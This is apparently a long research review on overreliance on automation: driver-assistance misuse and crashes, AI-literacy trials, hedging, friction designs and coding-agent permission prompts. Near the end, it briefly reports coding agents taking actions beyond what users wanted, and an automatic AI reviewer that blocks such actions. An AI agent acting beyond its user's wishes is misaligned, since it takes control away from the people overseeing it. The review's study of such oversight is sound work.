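Regulators can act against misleading marketing without such an experiment. California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and unlawful (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). From May 2021, Tesla had also advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to Electrek (2026), the judge wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to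 mislead consumers".

A judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first gave the company time to change its marketing. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) says that Tesla avoided the suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving".

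The ruling establishes that the marketing was misleading, but not how many drivers it misled or whether any crashed as a result. Like Tesla, Ford has advertised inattentive driving. Fortune (2026) describes a commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct an orchestra.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of how people behaved in cars with partial automation. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel. Drivers could clear a reminder by turning the wheel slightly, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a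 dial.

The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated.

From the first week to the fourth, the number of initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number of escalations fell by 64%. But as the weeks passed, drivers spent a larger share of their time looking away from the road, doing other things or keeping both hands off the wheel during each alert and in the ten seconds before and after it. They had learned how to stop the alerts, and some used this skill to carry on with what they were doing.

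Sixteen escalations ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. Losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip didn't stop him from doing the same thing on later trips. The other 13 drivers had four lockouts between them, so for most of them the threat of a lockout was apparently enough, or they never came close to one. With only 14 drivers, one person can distort the averages. If most of the first driver's lockouts came early in the month, he could account for a good part of the fall in escalations.

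The other study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), followed 29 people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks and compared driving with and without Pilot Assist. It analysed the drivers as three groups of 10, 10 and nine because Volvo updated the software during the study. Each group ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often when the system was on. The two groups of ten became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month. The group of nine, who had the newest software, were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month.

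The researchers had recruited the nine drivers because they drove a lot on highways, where the system works best. These drivers may have learned to trust it within days, or they may have welcomed the chance to do other things from the start. The comparison with ordinary driving may also overstate how much distraction the system caused, because someone who wants to eat a sandwich may switch on Pilot Assist first.

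### Breaking the rule without knowing the risk

The Tesla study is good evidence that some drivers knowingly break the rules. A driver who looks at a phone, nudges the wheel just in time and looks down again must realise that he is supposed to be paying attention. But he may have no idea how likely a crash is, so he isn't necessarily taking an informed risk. James Reason called this combination a "misvention".

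Harkey suggested that the reminders might mislead people. If a car trains drivers to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, he said, "that's exactly what they'll do". A warning every three miles that is never followed by danger may also teach drivers that warnings don't mean much.

A month of driving can't correct such a mistake. The 14 drivers averaged fewer than 900 miles each with Autopilot on, far too few to learn anything about the chance of a fatal crash. Suppose looking at a phone for five seconds has a one in 10 million chance of killing the driver. If he values his life at $10 million, each look costs him $1 on average, so he would knowingly take the risk for any message worth more than that. If he looks 20 times a day, his chance of dying this way within 14 years is about 1%.

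These numbers are invented, and each look may be just as likely to kill someone else. Like the informed user who skips a $400 check, a driver could understand and accept the risk and still endanger other people more than he should.

### What stricter safeguards require

IIHS has published standards for how quickly cars should respond to inattention. A car should use two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds. By 20 seconds it should add a third kind or start slowing down, and by 35 seconds it should be slowing down. It should then call for help and lock the driver out of the driver-assistance system for the rest of the drive.

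In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), 11 of the first 14 systems tested were rated poor overall, two marginal and one, Lexus Teammate, acceptable. When the test driver looked away with both hands full, Teammate began its alerts after four seconds and an emergency slowdown after 16. Three systems took no emergency action, however long the driver ignored them. The Tesla systems tested were running pre-recall software.

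General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet every requirement for emergencies, and it met those for reminders too. Yet Super Cruise users had been the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving in the 2022 survey. Good safeguards may therefore limit what drivers do without correcting what they believe. They may even add to drivers' confidence, since most people in that survey said that reminders made them feel safer. (Taking more risk because one feels protected is called risk compensation.)

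### The Benavides verdict

In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

A federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the families and wasn't a defendant.

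McGee told the jury he had thought Autopilot would protect him from a serious crash if he made a mistake. If so, he knew he was looking away from the road but misunderstood what the car would do. He had reason to present himself that way, but less than most drivers would, because his own case was already settled.

The jury could accept both explanations. Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer conceded that McGee was negligent, but argued that Tesla should have switched Autopilot off as soon as drivers showed signs of distraction. Tesla maintains that McGee was "solely at fault", according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*.

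Cases like this are unusual because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, as Marquette University Law School points out. In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible would have collected nothing from Tesla. A maker therefore faces a greater risk of liability when misuse harms a bystander than when it harms only the driver, even if the driver and the car did the same things.

Tesla has appealed. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, roughly $130 million. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

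### Two crashes with eye-tracking cameras

Ford's BlueCruise, unlike the Autopilot in the field study, has a camera that tracks the driver's eyes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

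In the San Antonio crash, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. He looked away from the road for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, and received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, glancing at the road for 0.4 seconds or less after each look. BlueCruise gives an alert after five seconds of continuously looking away, and each glance at the road restarted the count.

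He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". He may have believed it. A driver who looks up often enough to avoid alerts could easily conclude that this is enough to be safe.

The European safety rating programme Euro NCAP has a stricter test, which requires a warning when a driver's glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit, but another warning might not have saved anyone, because he had received one eight seconds before the crash and soon looked away again.

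In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. The camera recorded her as looking at the windscreen, but she was probably looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position, the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The NTSB calls this intentional misuse and thinks she held the phone there to avoid alerts. That is plausible, but investigators couldn't interview her, and people also hold phones high to keep the road in view.

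The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system wasn't a factor in either crash. This is hard to reconcile with its own statement that it couldn't establish how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with BlueCruise. Even a driver who had used it for years might not have known that Ford's adaptive cruise control doesn't slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 miles an hour. Ford designed it this way because it was worried about false alarms and sudden braking, but the owner's manual doesn't mention the limit. Both cars were going faster than 65, and Ford wouldn't have expected their separate emergency braking to work in those conditions either.

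### Sleeping drivers and incomplete records

Dangerous inattention continues in newer cars. NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Before falling asleep, some of these drivers may have decided to drive while tired because the car would steer. The videos can't show how common the problem is, and some may be staged.

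Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA is investigating Full Self-Driving itself. In one inquiry, covering 3.2 million Teslas, the agency is examining whether the system fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers about it. Another inquiry follows more than 50 reports of traffic violations. Without a warning about poor visibility, even a careful driver may misjudge when to take over.

In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* identified three more deadly crashes in partly redacted federal records that listed one of Tesla's systems as engaged. Even an accurate entry can mislead if the driver overrode the system. In a crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her family's home in Texas, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal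 Crash, NTSB Says*. Pedal data can't show whether he did so by mistake or on purpose.

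## Education and warnings

Education can correct what a user believes about a tool's failure rate, so it should most help the mistaken user in the earlier example. But hearing the true rate may not be enough, because she also has to believe that it applies to her own work, remember it when she has a draft in front of her, and know how to check the draft.

Researchers have tested four ways of teaching or warning people. General lessons explain how AI works and why it makes mistakes. Short briefings cover one task or one type of question. Standing disclaimers stay on the screen and are the same for every answer. Hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", appear in particular answers.

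### General lessons about AI

People who know more about AI sometimes rely on it less. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) cites a study of clinicians who chose treatments with an AI's help. Those who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose what the AI recommended than those who were extremely familiar with it. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, so a trial is needed to show whether teaching helps.

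Puppart and Aru ran an experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly chose 19 to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Those students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading. The other 17 read only a short introduction to ChatGPT. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

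| | Read the lesson | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct solutions | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference for correct solutions was statistically reliable, but the difference for wrong ones could easily be due to chance. Overall, students who had read the lesson made the right choice 57.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for students who had not. Those who read it seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones.

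But the trial had too few students to show that the lesson failed to reduce overreliance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests the lesson could have lowered overreliance by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by as much as 13. Puppart and Aru suspect that a larger trial wouldn't find a large effect, but theirs doesn't rule one out. They also cite a 2023 trial by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely to rely on AI either too much or too little.

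The Estonian students may not have had much to learn about ChatGPT's limits. Those who read the lesson felt they had learned more than the others about how it works and how to use it, but not reliably more about its limits. If they already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, their problem was finding the mistakes in these solutions, or making the effort to look.

A longer lesson that included practice had clearer effects. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026) studied 116 pupils in grades 8 and 9 at a French middle school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop, where they learned how chatbots work and fail, then practised judging prompts, evaluating answers and asking again. Two days later, all 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out important information.

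Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Both groups accepted the good prompts about equally often, so there was no clear sign of the general suspicion seen in Estonia. The workshop pupils also scored slightly higher on the problems, with 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

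The researchers assigned whole classes to the two groups by timetable, and they left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The groups may therefore have differed in ability from the start. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against other sources, which someone with an invented reference needs to do.

The practice may have helped because it taught pupils what to do with their doubts. Pupils who hadn't attended the workshop tended to get worse results when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it, while those who had attended could reword a good prompt without losing marks. Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking didn't predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. A company that only asks its staff whether an AI course was useful may therefore learn little about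 whether it worked.

### Briefings about a particular task

A briefing can warn users about specific tasks instead of making them worry about everything. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Chiang and Yin, in which a short text warned people that an AI did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. The warning significantly reduced overreliance.

In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested two briefings on Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched an animation, some looked at a set of images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how willing they would be to ask ChatGPT various health questions. Average willingness to ask the riskier questions was about 3.1 in the control group, 2.7 after the images and 2.4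 after the animation. Neither briefing changed people's willingness to ask the less risky questions.

This is what a good lesson should do, and with 592 participants, the trial is much stronger evidence than the one in Estonia. But it measured only what people said they would do, and someone who says she wouldn't ask a chatbot about chest pain might still do so in the middle of the night.

A workplace briefing could give staff the AI tool's error rate on their own task. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that everyday users may not know what a score of 85% on a standard AI test means for them, and suggests simpler summaries of how well users can expect a model to perform. A firm could tell its analysts, for example, that eight of the last 100 references the tool supplied for their reports were wrong.

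### Standing disclaimers

A disclaimer that appears with every answer can at most remind the user to check, because it doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested explicit reminders to verify an AI's output, and Puppart and Aru cite it as evidence that such reminders reduce overreliance.

Telling people to distrust AI has worked less well. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI, and the researchers made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to harm it.

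Disclaimers may also lose their effect with repetition. The lawyer in Washington, DC, who admitted ignoring LexisNexis's warning to check citations had used the product for months without trouble, so the warning had presumably appeared alongside many good answers.

Another approach is to tell people what values an AI might have, rather than that it makes mistakes. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied on AI less when writing if researchers had told them this. That could help a writer who wants to keep her own opinions, but people who rely on AI less don't necessarily check it more.

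### Uncertainty beside an answer

Users see a hedge just when they are deciding whether to trust an answer. In an early experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw an AI's answers, adapted from replies Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. All participants could look things up online.

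Some participants saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") on half of the AI's answers, and others saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but..."). The table shows the share of questions each group answered correctly.

| | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| AI without hedges | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 40.1% | 88.7% |
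| AI with first-person hedges | 47.8% | 90.2% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, a statistically reliable difference. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, even people who saw first-person hedges did much worse than people who had no AI.

The hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They probably worked by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

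Hedging a correct answer can make people less accurate. In the impersonal group, people got 94.8% of questions right when the AI's correct answer had no hedge, but 83.1% when it had one. A tool that hedged mainly when it was wrong would avoid most of this loss. Kim and colleagues cite research from the time which found that language models often expressed doubt about correct answers or confidence in wrong ones.

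The wording of an answer can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began with the more neutral "I would answer it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". A model that sounds certain when it is wrong could therefore undo much of what a user learned on a course.

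Companies may have a commercial reason to make their tools sound confident. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

### Rejecting good answers

General suspicion does more harm as tools improve. The experiments in Estonia and on medical questions partly obscure this because the AI was wrong half the time. Suppose the Estonian lesson had the same effect on students using a tool that is wrong only one time in 20. For every 100 answers, they would reject about 17 more correct answers and less than one more wrong answer.

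The harm of rejecting a correct answer depends on what people can do next. Puppart and Aru left ChatGPT's solution out of the options students chose from afterwards, so anyone who rejected a correct solution was bound to get the puzzle wrong. At work, a user who doubts a correct reference can look it up and keep it, losing only the time the check takes.

Some people reject correct answers even when they haven't been warned about AI errors. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz problems. In 14.6% of attempts, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. They did this more often than they followed an incorrect suggestion. A warning about hallucinations would probably have made these students do worse.

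### Seeing the tool fail

Users who catch a tool making a mistake in their own work learn that it can fail on tasks like theirs and that its mistakes can look convincing, which they wouldn't learn from a general warning. Catching these mistakes may matter even more for optimistic users, since giving people information has mostly done little to change their views of their personal risk.

Experience helps only if people find out that an answer was wrong. In the experiments with a misleading AI adviser described earlier, participants learned to discount its advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Even people who see failures sometimes react too little. In Anthis and colleagues' study of AI-drawn diagrams, participants who saw five failures instead of one lowered their bids by much less than the change in the odds justified.

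People can also overreact to a tool's mistakes. Puppart and Aru cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. None of these studies compared people who saw a tool fail on their own work with people who only received a warning, so they don't prove that experience teaches more, though that is plausible.

A trainer could combine education and warnings by giving staff ten AI drafts with known errors and then showing each person which errors they missed. Optimistic staff would learn how often they miss errors, which a lecture can't show them. The trainer should also include some correct drafts, so that people who reject everything see their mistakes too.

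### Knowledge and overconfidence

Knowing more about AI may not help people judge their own work with it. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports the two studies behind the overestimation findings that Aalto University publicised. In the first, 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. On average they solved 13.0 but thought they had solved 16.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI higher tended to overestimate their scores by more, with a correlation of .21.

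The second study had 452 participants, of whom 245 used ChatGPT, and the researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates. The correlation among the AI users was almost the same, at .20. (The researchers didn't give the questionnaire on AI knowledge to the others.)

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but this overstates the results. Self-rated technical knowledge had a correlation of about .2 with how much people overestimated themselves, so it accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The link may not come from knowledge, because people who overrate their test scores may also overrate their understanding of AI. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this problem with self-reported literacy.

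The second study also suggests that AI did not cause all of the overconfidence, since participants who worked without it overestimated their scores by 3.9 problems, compared with 3.8 for those who used it.

Another study suggests that students can know about AI's risks without noticing them in a particular case. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students, most of them in computer or data science, how concerned they were about 12 named risks, such as bias and loss of privacy. The students also judged ten AI applications, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, without being told the risks. They expressed much more concern about the named risks than about the applications. Students in AI-related subjects worried more than the others about the named risks, but they saw less risk in the applications and were more willing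 to adopt them.

We should expect part of this gap, because naming a risk draws attention to it. A student may also know that hiring software can be biased and still think a particular platform is worth using. The comparison between subjects is weak, since only 23 students came from outside the AI-focused programmes. Still, an employee might well be able to explain hallucination in an exam but not think of it when a report is due.

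### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act took effect in February 2025. As adopted, it required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The training had to take account of people's knowledge and experience and of how they would use the AI. In November 2025, in the proposal that led to the 2026 amendments, the European Commission suggested replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and member states to encourage such training.

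Neither version requires an employer to show that its staff check AI output more carefully afterwards. An organisation might therefore try to meet the original duty with a short text like the one in the Estonian trial. Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Governance in Higher Education* that AI ethics education lacks robust evidence on which teaching methods work.

None of the trials described here tested a legal duty to provide training. To test whether such a duty changes behaviour, researchers could compare how many errors reached clients before and after training became compulsory, preferably also tracking similar organisations that had no such duty. Course completion rates wouldn't be enough, because the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell tracked its lawyers' AI training and still filed a motion containing hallucinations.

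### What education leaves unchanged

Education is most likely to help users who lack a particular fact and would act on it if they knew it, such as a lawyer who thinks ChatGPT looks up cases. It will probably help optimistic users less, unless it shows them their own mistakes.

Users who already know the risk are a different problem. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) calls AI literacy "the equipment" and vigilance "the decision to pick it up", arguing that knowledge of AI is useful only to someone already disposed to evaluate its output. But the informed user in the earlier example chooses to skip the check because she expects it to be more trouble than the errors it would catch, and another lesson on error rates wouldn't change that.

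Teaching a user about the people her errors affect might persuade her to check the AI tool's output. She would start checking if she counted the harm to them as her own loss. None of these trials taught people about harm to others, so they can't show how many users would respond to that information. If she already knows about the harm and doesn't count it, someone has to make checking easier, penalize skipping it or take away the choice.

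## Friction and easier checking

The informed user in the earlier example skips a $400 check because she correctly expects to lose only $300 by skipping it. A designer might change the user's choice by adding friction or making the check cheaper.

### How much friction it takes

This user will prefer to check only if friction adds more than $100 to the cost of skipping. Suppose her time is worth $100 an hour and the check takes four hours. The friction would have to waste more than an hour of her time for every draft she doesn't check. A 30-second pause costs her less than a dollar, and if she has a deadline she will probably wait it out and still skip the check.

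A pause may not make skipping a check more work than doing it. If a tool makes everyone wait 30 seconds for an answer, people who check the answer wait just as long as people who don't. To discourage skipping, the tool has to delay only the people who skip, for example by making them explain in writing why they haven't opened the sources. Even that fails if they can tick a box falsely saying that they have.

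A tool that cuts the cost of checking to $250 leads her to check without slowing anyone down. She pays $250 to avoid an expected loss of $300, so she is $50 better off. Friction worth $110 would also make her check, but she would then pay $400 and be $100 worse off than before. In both cases, checking prevents an average of $600 in harm to other people per draft.

The cheaper check also has to be good at finding errors. If it finds only a share d of them, it is worth her while when

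**cost of checking < d × p × L**

The expected loss, p × L, is still $300 here, so a $250 check has to find more than 83% of the errors to be worth paying for. If it finds 80%, it saves her $240 on average, which is less than it costs, so skipping it is the right choice for her own finances.

Friction may still work because someone who has to stop for a moment may notice that an answer looks wrong. This calculation leaves out that possibility, which most of the research on friction tests.

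### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt people to make them think more carefully. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but picked the wrong ingredient to remove a quarter of the time.

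In the first design, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image and waited 30 seconds for its suggestion. In the second, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then change it. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs, which showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with a version that had no AI.

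| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter but hardly changed overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% with the ordinary ones, by a rough calculation from these figures. The extra thought seems to have led them to reject some good suggestions too. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment can't show whether waiting, answering first or having to ask works best.

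Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of five). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction could therefore end up with the ones that leave users most exposed to errors.

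Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing designs may mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence for this depends on whether one looks at the whole task or only at the choice of ingredient to remove. When the AI was wrong, these participants got the whole task right 11% of the time with the forcing designs and 2% with the ordinary ones. The other half of the sample got it right 6% and 3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. But both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

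Newer experiments with language models have had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained planted errors. Before giving a final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

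People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. Another analysis in the paper, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked.

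Answering before seeing the AI's answer can also backfire when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people conflicting documents and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o at different stages. The table shows their average essay scores.

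| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Those who had to start alone did better if they had half an hour and worse if they had ten minutes. The differences between the 30-minute groups could each be due to chance, but the overall reversal is statistically reliable. The experiment measured the quality of the essays, not whether people caught false answers, and the researchers found no sign in testing that the chatbot misrepresented the documents. The result still suggests that a rule to think first would most harm the work of people with tight deadlines, who already have the strongest reason to skip a check.

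Users can also spend the extra effort on getting past the obstacle. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with six awkward versions of a chatbot. One showed its answer only while the user held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys. Another replied only with questions, and a third required prompts of at least 20 words. All six made the tasks slower and more demanding, though people felt more strongly that the writing was their own.

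The friction helped when people spent the effort working out what they wanted to write, but not when they spent it managing the interface. While designing the 20-word minimum, Chen and Gero found that users could easily get round it by padding their prompts, so they had to block repetition. Drivers who learned to nudge the steering wheel to silence a reminder got round it in much the same way. The study measured memory, workload and ownership, so its results don't show whether any of the six designs would help users catch an error.

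### Prompts that people stop reading

A confirmation prompt requires the user to approve an action before the software carries it out. Approving takes one click, so the prompt works only if people read it. People tend to stop reading prompts that keep appearing without anything going wrong, an effect psychologists call habituation.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) provided some of the first large-scale evidence, drawn from more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only about a third of Firefox's. By default, Firefox remembered the sites a user had approved, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings, which may explain part of the gap. People took warnings about malware and phishing more seriously, clicking through about a quarter of Chrome's and a tenth of Firefox's. The click-through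 rates don't show how many of the users who continued had a good reason to.

Coding agents ask for approval far more often than browsers do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a planted, clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this decline, but so could a tendency for people who click quickly to get through more prompts.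 The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most programmers.

People understandably stop reading prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly. A programmer would then spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command she caught. That could well be worthwhile if the command would delete a customer database, but almost all of the reading would feel to her like wasted effort.

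Anthropic reports that 62% of users had removed some of this friction, either by using a mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. Some of these users may have set up a safe environment first, but frequent prompts may have left the others less protected than a few well-chosen ones would have.

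People are more likely to reject a request when it gives them something to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is probably easier to understand than a line of code, and it comes up less often. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how much better they are at spotting danger.

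Anthropic's solution is to have an AI system review most actions and involve the user only when necessary. If the system blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the test with planted commands, the automatic reviewer blocked 89%. Anthropic was using these results to justify a change to its product, and an earlier version of the reviewer did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Even so, an automatic reviewer has an obvious advantage over a person, who can get bored after reading dozens of prompts in a day.

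### Making checking cheaper

Maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues supported the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. The researchers varied how hard the answer was to check. The AI named one of four exits. For some participants, it also drew its route through the maze, and the route crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Other participants got the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right".

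Explanations helped only when checking them was much easier than doing the task. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong answers if they could see the route drawn. In smaller mazes, the drawing made no reliable difference, perhaps because solving the maze took little more effort than checking the route. The written directions were no better than no explanation, since following them step by step was hard work.

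The researchers also tried making the errors obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong, even when accepting it is easiest.

Errors in a language model's answer are hard to see at a glance, and the model's explanation may be as wrong as the answer. A link to a source is the closest thing to an easy check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult questions with a language model's help. Sources made them less likely to accept its wrong answers and more likely to accept its correct ones. General warnings often achieve less than this, because the sources made people more discerning as well as more cautious.

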